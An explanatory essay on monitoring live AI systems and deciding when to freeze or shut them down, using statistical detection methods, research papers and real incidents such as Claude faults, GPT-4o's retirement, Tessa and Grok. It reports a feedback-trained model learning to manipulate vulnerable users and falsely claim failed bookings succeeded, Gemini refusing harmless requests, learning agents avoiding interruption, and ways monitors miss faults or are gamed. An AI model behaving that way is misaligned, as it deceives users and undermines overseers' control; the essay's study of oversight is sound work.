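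An automatic classifier can check every reply immediately, but it makes mistakes. Suppose one catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If a fault triples the rate of harmful replies from 0.1% to 0.3%, the share of replies flagged rises by only about a sixth, from about 1.09% to 1.27%. The company then needs about 115,000 replies to detect the change, compared with 12,400 if the classifier made no mistakes. False flags cause most of this increase, because harmless replies are so much more common.

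The operator also has to tune CUSUM to a particular size of change. With the scores in the example, the total rises on average only if more than about 0.18% of replies are harmful. If a fault raised the rate only to 0.17%, the total would reach the threshold only through a chance cluster of harmful replies, which would take about 290,000 replies on average. A CUSUM tuned to a rise of that size would need about 80,000. An operator can run both, but this produces some extra false alarms.

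Some faults come and go, as Facebook's ranking fault of 2021 and 2022 did in five separate episodes. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) points out that the usual criteria may be unsuitable for short-lived changes, because an alarm may be of little use after the episode has ended.

### What to compare a new version with

A company that compares each version only with the one before can miss a slow decline, such as the fall in Composer's rate of editing. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compares each version with the original instead. Its experiments updated one model repeatedly, though the model did not learn from users. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, on medicine, then law, then programming, and later added finance and science. They scored safety out of 100, based on how well the model refused harmful requests, answered truthfully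 and avoided bias.

Ordinary training on these subjects cut the score from 91.4 to 43.6 after three rounds and to 24.9 after five. SafeAnchor reduces the damage by identifying the directions in the model's weights that matter most for safety and limiting how far training can move the model along them. It then checks the result:

1. After each round, the new version answers 200 harmful prompts.
2. Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe text, judges whether the model refused.
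3. If the refusal rate is more than 5% below the original model's, the system trains for another 200 steps on a mixture that includes safety examples.
4. It tests the model again and, if the rate is still too low, repeats the extra training once.

The test took about five minutes per round, so it would easily fit into a five-hour update interval. With SafeAnchor, the scores after the five rounds were 89.8, 87.1, 85.2, 83.4 and 81.6. The score never fell by more than about 3% in one round, so a rule that allowed a 5% loss from one version to the next would never have set off an alarm. The total loss from the original score passed 5% in the third round and reached almost 11% by the fifth.

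SafeAnchor's own check didn't prevent that decline. It measures only refusals, so some of the loss may have been in truthfulness or bias. The paper gives two different counts of how often the check triggered extra training during the three-round runs, three times in 15 rounds in one place and twice in another. The check and the extra training added only 1.5 points to the final score, and the limits on the updates accounted for most of the benefit.

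A test with 200 prompts can also miss small changes. For a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests, the margin of error is about four percentage points if the prompts are a random sample of what users might ask. Reusing the same prompts makes versions easier to compare, but a live-learning system could become less safe on requests that the test does not include.

### When the monitor goes out of date

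*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) studies image classifiers that adjust their own weights to new pictures after release. These pictures come without correct labels, so a monitor has to estimate the error rate from the model's uncertainty, by counting the pictures on which uncertainty exceeds a set level.

That level has to change with the model. One popular adaptation method trains the model to be more certain, so its uncertainty falls even when it is wrong. A monitor tuned to the released version would then miss more and more mistakes. The researchers therefore reset the level after every update, using the same 1,000 labelled pictures each time. Their alarm sounds once it is statistically clear that the average error since release exceeds the original error by more than five percentage points.

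The alarm worked well in most tests. It sounded within 25 batches on badly distorted pictures and did not sound on undistorted ones. It also detected a model that had learned so fast that it gave every picture the same label. But for methods that adapt only the last layer of a model, uncertainty tracked error poorly and the alarm failed, even on severe distortions. The researchers had to use a different measure. An operator who changes how a system learns may therefore have to rebuild its monitor.

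Averaging the error rate over the whole period since release also slows detection. Suppose a system works normally for 100 days and its error rate then jumps by 20 percentage points. Even if the true error rate is known exactly, the average will not exceed the five-point tolerance until 34 days later. CUSUM avoids this delay because its total never falls below zero. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that their delays may be too long where a late alarm does much more harm than a false one. They suggest a looser limit on false alarms, like the run length that CUSUM uses.

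### Stopping one answer at a time

A company can stop a harmful reply without waiting for evidence about the whole system. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, July 2026) describes a simple way to do this. A second model, the verifier, scores an answer or conversation for safety as it unfolds, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold $\lambda$. The company can then cut the answer off, use a stronger verifier or ask a person to look.

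To set the threshold, the operator collects $n$ labelled examples and measures $\hat R(\lambda)$, the share of safe examples that a given threshold would wrongly flag. The operator then picks the highest threshold for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the false-alarm rate that the operator will accept. This keeps the rate below $\epsilon$ on average. A stricter version keeps it below $\epsilon$ with high probability, at the cost of missing more harmful answers.

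The team tested the monitor on wrong solutions to mathematical problems and on harmful conversations. False alarms stayed within the chosen limits. When the monitor caught a wrong mathematical solution, it flagged it after about half of the steps. A more complicated method caught more of the wrong solutions but took longer to flag them.

The results depended heavily on the verifier. On one set of harmful answers, the monitor caught nearly all of them with a verifier trained on similar examples. On conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model into misbehaving, it used the general-purpose Llama Guard and caught fewer than 80%. With false alarms limited to about 30%, the monitor caught over 90% of one model's wrong solutions when it used a specialised verifier, and about half when it used the model's own confidence in its words, which takes less computation.

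A false-alarm limit of 30% would be useless in a real service, and even 5% would interrupt 50,000 of every million safe conversations. Stricter limits need more labelled examples: the formula requires at least 9,999 for a limit of one in 10,000. These examples have to resemble the system's current conversations. Each update to a live-learning system could make them less representative, so the operator would have to keep labelling new ones.

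These monitors score each conversation separately, so they cannot show whether the system as a whole has changed. An operator could combine the two methods by using the monitors to interrupt individual answers and feeding their flags into a CUSUM that triggers a freeze or rollback of the system.

### Harm that an average hides

Training on user feedback can produce a model that harms a small group and treats everyone else well. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on conversations that the users had given high or low ratings. Each round used conversations with the latest version of the model, much as Cursor's loop does.

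In one setting, users talked to the model as they might to a therapist, and some wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use. The researchers made 2% of the users "gameable", meaning they would reward the model for this encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from details in their background and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The researchers found the same pattern when they did not describe the gameable users as gullible.

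Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original, probably because the test questions did not contain the details that set off the behaviour. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's test scores but made little difference to the harm, even when those examples made up 75% of the data.

Monitoring a small group of users separately can reveal a harmful change sooner if the change mainly affects that group. In the earlier example, suppose the rate of harmful replies rises from 0.1% to 0.6% for 2% of users and stays at 0.1% for everyone else. The overall rate rises only to 0.11%, and the company would have to check about 3.3 million replies to detect the increase. If it monitored the group separately, it would need only about 2,800 of the group's replies, which is about how many a random sample of 140,000 replies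 would contain. The company could divide all its users into 50 such groups without increasing the total number of false alarms, because each group would supply only a fiftieth of the replies.

It is hard to know how to divide users into groups, because a company might not record the trait that the model has learned to exploit. Complaints won't reveal the affected group either, because those users are giving the model good ratings. The argument by Cursor's engineers that real users turn each trick into a bug report holds only when users mind the trick.

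Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations like those used in training, which outsiders usually cannot see. Another language model could identify the harmful replies in the therapy setting, but it did less well when the manipulation was subtle. In a second setting, where ticket bookings failed without the user knowing, the trained model learned to say that they had worked. When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the model stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking. Using a detector to filter training data can therefore lead the model to learn behaviour that the detector misses.

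Language models simulated the users and their ratings in these experiments, so the results do not show how often this happens with real people. The researchers got similar results with larger models, up to one with 27 billion parameters.

### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic's experience in 2025 shows what detection is like when the signal is weak. Its faults were engineering errors in the systems that run Claude, and no model was learning from users. They overlapped:

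- From August 5, the company's systems sent some requests for one model, Claude Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer inputs. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4.
- From August 25, a configuration error made some models insert unlikely words or characters, such as Thai script in an English answer. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.
- In late August, new code exposed an old fault in a compiler, a program that translates code for the chips. It sometimes made Claude overlook the most likely next word. Anthropic reversed the change for one model on September 4 and for another on September 12.

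Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. The first fault initially affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29 a routine change in how the company spread requests across its servers sent many more of them to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped that day, but staff did not immediately connect them with the change. At the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

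The wait is partly because a rare fault barely changes the overall complaint rate. Suppose users complain about 1% of normal answers and 2% of misdirected ones. When the fault affects 0.8% of requests, the overall complaint rate rises from 1% to 1.008%, and CUSUM would need about 50 million answers to detect it at the earlier false-alarm rate. When the fault affects 16% of requests, the rate rises to 1.16%, and CUSUM would need about 130,000 answers. Making the fault 20 times as common therefore cuts the number of answers needed by a factor of nearly 400.

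The average also hid how unevenly the fault affected users. Once the system had sent one message to the wrong server, it tended to send later messages in that conversation there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server, and some had much worse service than the overall figure suggested. Comparing complaints by server might have revealed the problem sooner.

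Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce. The company responded with more sensitive tests, a check for unexpected characters, and a plan to run quality tests continuously on the live service.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traced a new wave of complaints to three product changes. Again, none involved learning from users. The first, on March 4, reduced how long the model reasoned by default, and Anthropic reversed it after 34 days. The second, which made Claude forget its earlier reasoning, lasted 15 days. The third, an instruction to write shorter answers, had passed several weeks of internal testing. A broader set of tests found that it lowered one score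 by 3%, and Anthropic removed it after four days.

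## What does a needless stop cost, and where should the threshold lie?

If shutting down a system costs $200,000 and would avoid $1.8 million of harm, its operator should shut it down once the chance that the harm is real passes 10%. If a freeze costing $5,000 would avoid the same harm, a chance of about 0.3% is enough.

These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to find. A company can calculate the revenue it loses while a service is down, but it will have much more trouble estimating what users lose when a chatbot they rely on disappears, or how many false alarms staff will put up with before they stop reading the alerts.

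### What users lose

Some of the best evidence on users' losses comes from two updates that abruptly changed how a chatbot behaved. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes a study in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update.

In the first update, in February 2023, the companion app Replika stopped its chatbots from taking part in erotic roleplay, and the share of forum posts with a negative tone rose from 13% to 38%. The second update moved ChatGPT from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August 2025, after which the negative share rose from 20% to 33%. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forums and 15% on the ChatGPT forums also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

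For adults outside Italy, Replika's change came close to a needless stop. Italy's data protection authority had ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content, but Replika removed the feature worldwide. It restored the feature on March 24, seven weeks after the order, but only for people who had signed up before February.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on Replika alone, checked whether forum posts would have become more negative anyway. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after the update, whereas it fell by one point over the same weeks of 2022. The later study found a larger rise, so the size of the effect depends on how researchers measure it. The team also asked 120 users to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they would mourn various losses.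 Losing Replika averaged 64, a favourite brand 47 and a pet 75.

People who post on these forums are more enthusiastic than the average user, and a post that mentions depression is not a diagnosis. Both changes also looked permanent when they happened. An hour-long shutdown with a notice saying when the service will return should hurt users much less.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on August 7, 2025, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI was replacing an old product with a new one, not responding to an alarm, but users lost a familiar version overnight, as they would in a rollback.

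Protests began within hours of GPT-4o's removal, and OpenAI restored it as an option within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the first nine days, written by only 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work. One person who used it in a creative business called its sudden loss "a huge blow to business". Lai argues that taking away users' choice helped to turn individual complaints into a collective protest, though the data show only an association.

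GPT-4o then stayed available for another six months. In late September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model partway through, regardless of which model the user had picked. This was in effect a restriction, and it added to the protest. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If the total is the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in early 2025, that is 500,000 people.

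OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice this time. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users spent it building their own versions. OpenAI's monitors can't protect people who move to a home-made substitute. On February 17 the company also stopped offering programmers the version that had tracked the GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Wu notes that the newest fixed copy they could still use dated from November 2024.

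Chinese users fared worse in the summer of 2026. A rule banning AI services "that lead to emotional dependence" took effect in July (quoted in Sixth Tone, *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*, 2026). ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent withdrew their companion apps (Stanciuc, *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight*, 2026). One user, Li Linlin, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. She cried for days and never got to say goodbye (Fu, *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations*, 2026).

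It is unclear how an operator should weigh this grief, because the stop causes it, but the dependence behind it may be the harm that the stop was meant to end. OpenAI listed less "emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. De Freitas says that attachment to an AI is not a problem in itself and can make people more resilient. A reasonable approach is to count the distress of a sudden loss as a harm of stopping, and to reduce it with notice, saved conversations and a way to return to the old version.

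### Two weeks without AI

Most users are less attached than this, and an experiment suggests that many can do without AI for a while. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, using software that blocked more than 30 assistants. About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity.

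The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and met more people in person. Some in the two-week group asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. The researchers found no significant difference in how long people worked, but they did not measure how much people got done.

Participants had to agree to give up AI for $40 a week to join the study, so they valued it at no more than about 24 cents an hour. An hour's shutdown for a million such users would therefore cost at most about $240,000, close to the invented $200,000. But people whose livelihood or closest relationship depended on a chatbot would probably not have signed up. Participants also knew when the break would start and end, unlike someone whose coding agent stops halfway through a task.

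Users lose far less from a freeze than from a shutdown, because they keep the service and miss only the improvements that learning would have brought. When those improvements are as modest as Composer's, a day's delay is a small loss.

### Ignored alarms and deliberate ones

A false alarm also makes people less likely to act on the next one. At Citigroup, staff loosened a control that was going off too often, and it was still loose when a trader made the $444 billion mistake two years later. A desk at the bank also failed to pass on hundreds of alerts that day, though perhaps because its staff were busy rather than tired of alarms. Some stops also do damage themselves, as when the trading pauses of August 2015 added to the confusion in the market.

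Attackers may set off the switch to damage a rival or silence a service they dislike. How hard this is depends on the trigger. Suppose a chatbot sends 100 million replies a day, of which 0.1% are harmful. To triple that rate, attackers would have to get it to produce 200,000 more harmful replies a day. If the trigger were complaints instead, and users normally sent 5,000 a day, 10,000 false ones would triple the number. Attackers could also try to force a rollback to an old version with a weakness they know about.

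One defence is to control who can give the stop order. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper on learning systems that people can interrupt, Orseau and Armstrong say that a stop signal should work only in the ways the designers specified, and they mention a digitally signed message. A signature keeps strangers from giving the order, but it doesn't stop false evidence from persuading an authorised person to give it or from triggering an automatic rule. To guard against false evidence, the operator needs a second source, such as a random sample of conversations.

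### The stopping rule

Suppose an operator has seen a worrying change. Let $p$ be the probability that it is harmful, $C$ the cost of a needless stop, and $L$ the harm that stopping now would avoid, less the cost of the stop itself. The operator can make two mistakes:

| | The change is harmful | The change is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | No avoidable loss | $C$ |
| Carry on | $L$ | No loss |

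Stopping has an expected cost of $(1-p)C$ and carrying on has an expected cost of $pL$. The operator should stop when carrying on costs more:

$$pL > (1-p)C \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C}{C+L}.$$

With $C$ = \$200,000 and $L$ = \$1.8 million, the threshold is 200,000 / 2,000,000, or 10%. At exactly 10%, stopping and continuing have the same expected cost of \$180,000. An operator who uses this threshold will make many needless stops. If every alarm came with a probability of 12%, about 88 stops in 100 would be unnecessary, but the operator would still be right to make all of them.

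If a freeze costs $5,000, the threshold falls to 5,000 / 1,805,000, or about 0.3%. The threshold should therefore be much lower for cheap stops than for expensive ones.

A freeze rarely avoids as much harm as a shutdown, though, because the faulty version stays in service. Suppose it avoids half as much, or $900,000. Its threshold rises only to about 0.6%. Compared with the freeze, a shutdown avoids only another $900,000 and costs another $195,000 if the alarm is false, so it becomes the better choice only when $p$ passes 195,000 / 1,095,000, or about 18%. Between 0.6% and 18%, the operator should freeze the system and keep investigating before deciding whether to shut it down.

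### From an alarm to a probability

A detector's accuracy is not the same thing as $p$, which also depends on how common harmful changes are. Suppose one update in 200 is harmful, and an alarm sounds for 90% of harmful updates and 5% of harmless ones. The probability that an alarm is true is then

$$p = \frac{0.005 \times 0.9}{0.005 \times 0.9 + 0.995 \times 0.05} \approx 8.3\%.$$

One alarm of this kind justifies a freeze but not a $200,000 shutdown. If a second, independent test with the same error rates also raised an alarm, $p$ would rise to about 62%, and the operator should shut the system down. Two classifiers trained on the same examples may not be independent, because they may make the same mistakes.

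A model that updates every five hours would set off this alarm about once every four days, and 11 of every 12 alarms would be false. In a year, the operator would make about 87 needless freezes, costing roughly $440,000 in total, and get about eight true alarms. If staff grew so used to false alarms that they ignored one true alarm in ten, at $1.8 million per missed alarm, the expected loss would be about $1.4 million a year, or about three times the cost of the freezes. A threshold based only on the price of each stop would leave out this larger expense. An automatic freeze avoids much of it because it doesn't depend on staff responding to the alarm.

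### The case for waiting

The 10% threshold assumes that the operator must stop the system now or never. Usually the operator can check again in an hour, so stopping now avoids only that hour's harm. If that harm would be $50,000 and the hour will settle the question, the threshold becomes 200,000 / 250,000, or 80%, and an operator who is 30% sure should wait. How fast the harm builds up matters more here than how large it could become. Knight Capital was losing about $10 million a minute. At that rate, with the same $200,000 cost of stopping, waiting even one minute would be worthwhile only if $p$ were below 2%.

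Waiting is useful only if it produces evidence. A company that checks one reply a second would need more than three hours to detect the tripling of harmful replies in the earlier example. An hour of checking would not be enough, so the threshold should lie somewhere between 10% and 80%. Detecting a rise of only 10% in harmful replies would take weeks, and anyone who proposes to "wait and see" should say how long that will take.

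Past incidents also suggest stopping early, because a short wait tends to turn into a long one. Facebook's engineers spent five months looking for their ranking fault. In a live-learning system, the harm per hour may also rise as later versions train on users' reactions to the faulty one and the system writes more bad notes into its memory. An operator who decides to wait can limit this by freezing the learning and setting a deadline for stopping the system unless the evidence has improved.

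### Weaknesses of the rule

The threshold depends heavily on the estimate of harm. If the harm in the first example were ten times smaller, the threshold would be 53% instead of 10%, and if it were ten times larger, 1%. Few people could say in the first hours of an incident which estimate is right. A company should therefore agree on rough figures beforehand, when nobody is defending a particular product, and put more trust in conclusions that hold across the whole range. The low threshold for a $5,000 freeze is fairly robust, staying below 3% even if the harm is only $180,000.

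Harm to people is also hard to price. An operator has no market price to help it decide how much weight to give a 1% chance of another mental health crisis like those among ChatGPT's users. But every threshold implies a figure, even if the operator refuses to name one. If a needless stop costs $200,000 and a company won't stop until it is 90% sure of harm, it is acting as if the harm were worth about $22,000, which its managers may find harder to defend than a wish to be certain.

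Expected costs also don't distinguish between losses the company can repair and losses nobody can. A company can usually restore a service after a needless shutdown, but it can't bring back someone who has died or recall private data that strangers have copied. When the possible harm is permanent, this is a good reason to set the threshold lower than the formula gives. But every system has some chance of doing permanent harm, and an operator who gave that chance unlimited weight would never run anything. Stops can be permanent too, as Li Linlin's was. An operator should keep checkpoints and users' saved conversations through any stop, which makes a mistaken stop easier to reverse and lowers $C$.

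The party that loses from a needless stop is often not the one harmed by a late one. Suppose a company bears all of $C$ but only a tenth of $L$, because the rest falls on strangers. Its own threshold is then 53%, while the threshold for everyone together is still 10%. At any probability in between, the company does best by carrying on, but everybody else would be better off if it stopped. X was in roughly this position when Grok was undressing women in photographs, since X gained the traffic and the women bore the harm. Knight lost its own money, so it had a strong reason to stop as soon as it understood what was happening. The bias can also favor stopping too readily, since Italy's regulator did not have to answer to the adults elsewhere who lost a feature they had paid for.

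### How stops can change what a system learns

A system that learns from experience may also learn from being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Going out therefore earns an average reward of 0.5, less than sorting does, and the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the person only meant to keep it dry.

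To fix this, Orseau and Armstrong propose building the stop as a temporary takeover of the robot's choices rather than as an event in the world that ruins the trip. The robot then appears to have chosen to stop. They also propose using a learning method whose results don't depend on what the robot did during the takeover.

Q-learning is such a method. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step it moves that estimate towards

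$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new situation, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula uses the best action available in the new situation, whether or not the robot takes it. A forced stop therefore does not lower the estimated value of the step that led there.

A similar method called Sarsa moves its estimate towards $r + \gamma Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$, where $a_{\text{next}}$ is the action the robot takes next. If that action is a forced stop half the time, the stops lower the estimate. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, the best action outside is worth 1 and a forced stop is worth 0. Q-learning's estimate for stepping outside is then 0.9, while Sarsa's is 0.45, which is less than the 0.6 for staying in. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by updating Sarsa's estimate with an action the robot would have chosen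 itself instead of the forced one.

Q-learning is "off-policy", meaning it can learn the best behaviour while following a different one. Sarsa is "on-policy", meaning it learns the value of the behaviour it is following, including any interruptions.

The proof for Q-learning assumes that the robot faces a finite number of situations, can get from any of them to any other, and tries every action in each of them again and again. Constant interruptions would prevent the robot from trying every action, so the proof also requires a stop button that sometimes fails, though less and less often. No operator would accept such a button on a system that could do serious harm.

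Chatbots are also more like Sarsa than Q-learning. Cursor trains Composer on data from the version it is adjusting, which is the on-policy approach. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents simple test environments for learning systems, says that interruptions can also distort policy gradient methods. These are on-policy methods that adjust a system's behaviour directly. The paper adds that a simple modification sometimes fixes the distortion. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all such methods have an easy fix.

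A system should learn little from rare shutdowns of the whole system, especially if the operator restores an earlier checkpoint. Monitors that cut off individual answers thousands of times a day pose a larger risk. If a monitor wrongly interrupted many harmless conversations about medicines, and the training system scored each one as a failure, the model would learn to avoid the subject. Users would then miss out on good answers long after the false alarms had ended.

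Orseau and Armstrong warn that leaving interrupted conversations out of the training data is also likely to introduce a bias. Cursor had this problem when it discarded Composer's broken tool calls. An operator could instead ask reviewers to judge each interrupted answer on its merits, so that only harmful answers count against the model. With thousands of interruptions a day, reviewers could judge only a sample.

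## Should harm or public embarrassment set off the stop?

In October 2022, the head of a Massachusetts charity complained that Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders, had told her to avoid "unhealthy" snacks. Its operators quickly removed the wording and left Tessa on. Seven months later, a user posted on social media about weight-loss tips Tessa had given, and the operators took it offline almost at once.

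A harm-based trigger stops the system when somebody has measured an injury or credibly reported one. A credible report can also be about an output that specialists know to be dangerous, such as diet advice to someone with an eating disorder, so an operator need not wait until somebody falls ill. A reputational trigger stops the system when journalists, politicians or customers are angry enough. Many events set off both triggers, because injuries make people angry. The choice between them matters when a harmless answer makes a company look bad, or when a serious injury gets no public attention.

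### Why organisations abandon systems

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, looked for automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. The researchers, from the Data Justice Lab in Britain, asked experts for examples and searched news reports and government documents. They found 61 cases, studied 12 of them closely and interviewed 23 people. About half of the systems were already in use when the authorities stopped them. These were the most common factors:

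| Factor in the decision | Cases out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Officials doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Community groups or researchers criticised it | 26 |
| The press criticised it | 24 |
| Somebody took legal action | 19 |
| Officials worried about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| A government body reviewed it critically | 12 |
| Politicians intervened | 8 |

The most common factor in decisions to stop a system was doubt that it worked, rather than injury or embarrassment. Most decisions had several causes, so the counts overlap and we can't tell from them which cause was decisive. Public criticism was often not enough to stop a system. Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which wrongly accused thousands of people of owing money to the benefits system, ran for nearly four years despite critical reviews, press coverage and legal challenges.

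In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 campaigns against harmful systems, 24 of which had succeeded. They searched three databases of AI incidents, consulted experts and built a timeline for each case. A typical campaign went through discovery of the problem, diagnosis, publicity, dialogue with the owner, a decision and the "death" of the system, though not always in that order.

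Owners responded sooner to criticism that many people could see. Zoom users complained that the video-calling service's virtual backgrounds worked badly for people with darker skin, but the company responded only after one complaint went viral. Oregon officials dropped a tool for screening reports of child abuse two weeks after an Associated Press story, although the pilot had been running for four years. Companies withdrew consumer products faster than governments withdrew systems used on people who didn't know about them. Challenges that had to go to court took years. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent 2,000 hours and over $40,000 on experts to win a settlement over cuts to home care.

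Both studies probably overstate the effect of publicity, because the researchers found their cases largely through public records. Johnson and colleagues also chose cases with enough documentation to build a timeline. Harmful features that companies quietly switched off, and harms that nobody reported, would rarely appear in either collection. The 16 systems that survived criticism provide some comparison, but Johnson and colleagues report no statistical tests. They also note that owners seldom explained their decisions and may have had unstated reasons, such as pressure from shareholders.

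### Three stops that followed embarrassment

Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model trained on 48 million scientific articles, on November 15, 2022. It produced fluent nonsense, which scientists and others mocked online. The team paused the demo on November 17 but offered the models to interested researchers, according to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022). *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* (Snoswell and Burgess, 2022) adds that anyone could still use the code and that Meta's chief AI scientist complained about the public's reaction. Closing the website would have been a poor remedy if Meta had thought the model itself dangerous, because people could still run it without the website.

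Google's Gemini had a more specific fault. In February 2024, users found that it drew historical figures as people of the wrong race. Google paused all images of people three weeks after launching the feature and left the rest of Gemini running. Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, without allowing for requests where a range made no sense. Gemini had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests.

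The critics included Elon Musk, whose company xAI competed with Google, and an Indian minister who suggested that Gemini might have broken Indian law (Eastern Mirror, 2024). Whatever their motives, they were right about the images, which Raghavan himself called "embarrassing and wrong". But they complained of inaccuracy and offence, and nobody had measured an injury.

Tencent's removal of BabyQ is the clearest case of a stop without injury. The Chinese firm Turing Robot built BabyQ, a chatbot on Tencent's messaging service, QQ. In the summer of 2017, users shared screenshots in which it answered "no" when asked if it loved the Communist Party. XiaoBing, a Microsoft chatbot also known as XiaoIce, reportedly said it dreamed of going to America. *Chinese chatbots apparently re-educated after political faux pas* (Li and Jourdan, 2017) reports that Tencent took both off QQ for "adjustments". When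 the reporters asked BabyQ about the party on its developer's website, it suggested changing the subject.

Liu points out in *'My China Dream is moving to the United States'* that it is unclear whether the government ordered the removal or Tencent acted on its own. Either way, what counted as a fault depended on who could make trouble for the company.

### Tessa

Tessa was a chatbot that ran on the website of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, from February 2022. Its designers wrote all its replies in advance because they thought AI was not ready for the site's users. Cass, the company that ran Tessa, later added a feature that let it generate new answers. Cass said NEDA's contract covered the change, but NEDA said nobody had told it about the change.

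Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Sharon Maxwell, who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried Tessa in May 2023. The chatbot recommended that she lose one or two pounds a week and eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. A NEDA vice-president publicly accused her of lying, then deleted the comment. A psychologist got similar advice and posted that too. On May 30, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent NEDA her screenshots, the charity announced that it had taken Tessa down.

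The advice was dangerous for Tessa's users, so a harm-based trigger would have justified the stop. But earlier warnings had led only to small fixes. One was the October complaint. Cass said it had also corrected an answer from the new feature in early 2023, though NEDA's chief executive said she did not know which incident Cass meant.

The May advice was more explicit, which may explain the stronger response. NEDA was also already under public scrutiny. On May 24, National Public Radio had reported that the charity was closing its telephone helpline, whose staff had voted to unionise, and directing people to Tessa. The helpline had served nearly 70,000 people the year before, according to Fortune (2023). With the helpline and Tessa both closing, the same Massachusetts charity head asked what NEDA would do for those people. NEDA pointed to its screening tool and list of resources. Even a justified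 stop can leave users without help if the operator has already removed the alternative.

### What moved X to restrict Grok

Musk's social network X had much better evidence of harm in January 2026, when users were getting Grok to undress women and children in photographs and victims were publicly begging for it to stop. According to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), X first warned users that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, a response that left the feature running.

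On January 8, a day before Ofcom's deadline, X limited Grok's image generation to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of images, but critics called the limit "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*). By the time X announced a wider block on undressing real people on January 14, California's attorney general had opened an investigation and some countries had blocked Grok (LexisNexis, 2026, *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash*).

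The timing suggests that legal and political pressure moved X more than the injuries or the public anger, which had been obvious for days, but it isn't proof because X has not published its internal discussions. Public anger is a weak trigger when the people in charge are not embarrassed, and Musk had helped start the craze while X was getting record traffic.

The block also failed to stop much of the harm. Conger and colleagues found that Grok still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that its separate app and website still let users make sexual images in private. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that Reuters later found Grok would make sexualised pictures even when users said that the people in them had not consented. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*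 (2026) reported that in June Grok was still hosting explicit deepfakes of famous women.

There is no sign that any of these five systems learned its fault from users while in service. They do show how much a stop can leave running:

| System | What people objected to | What the company stopped | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica | False scientific text | The public demo | The models and code |
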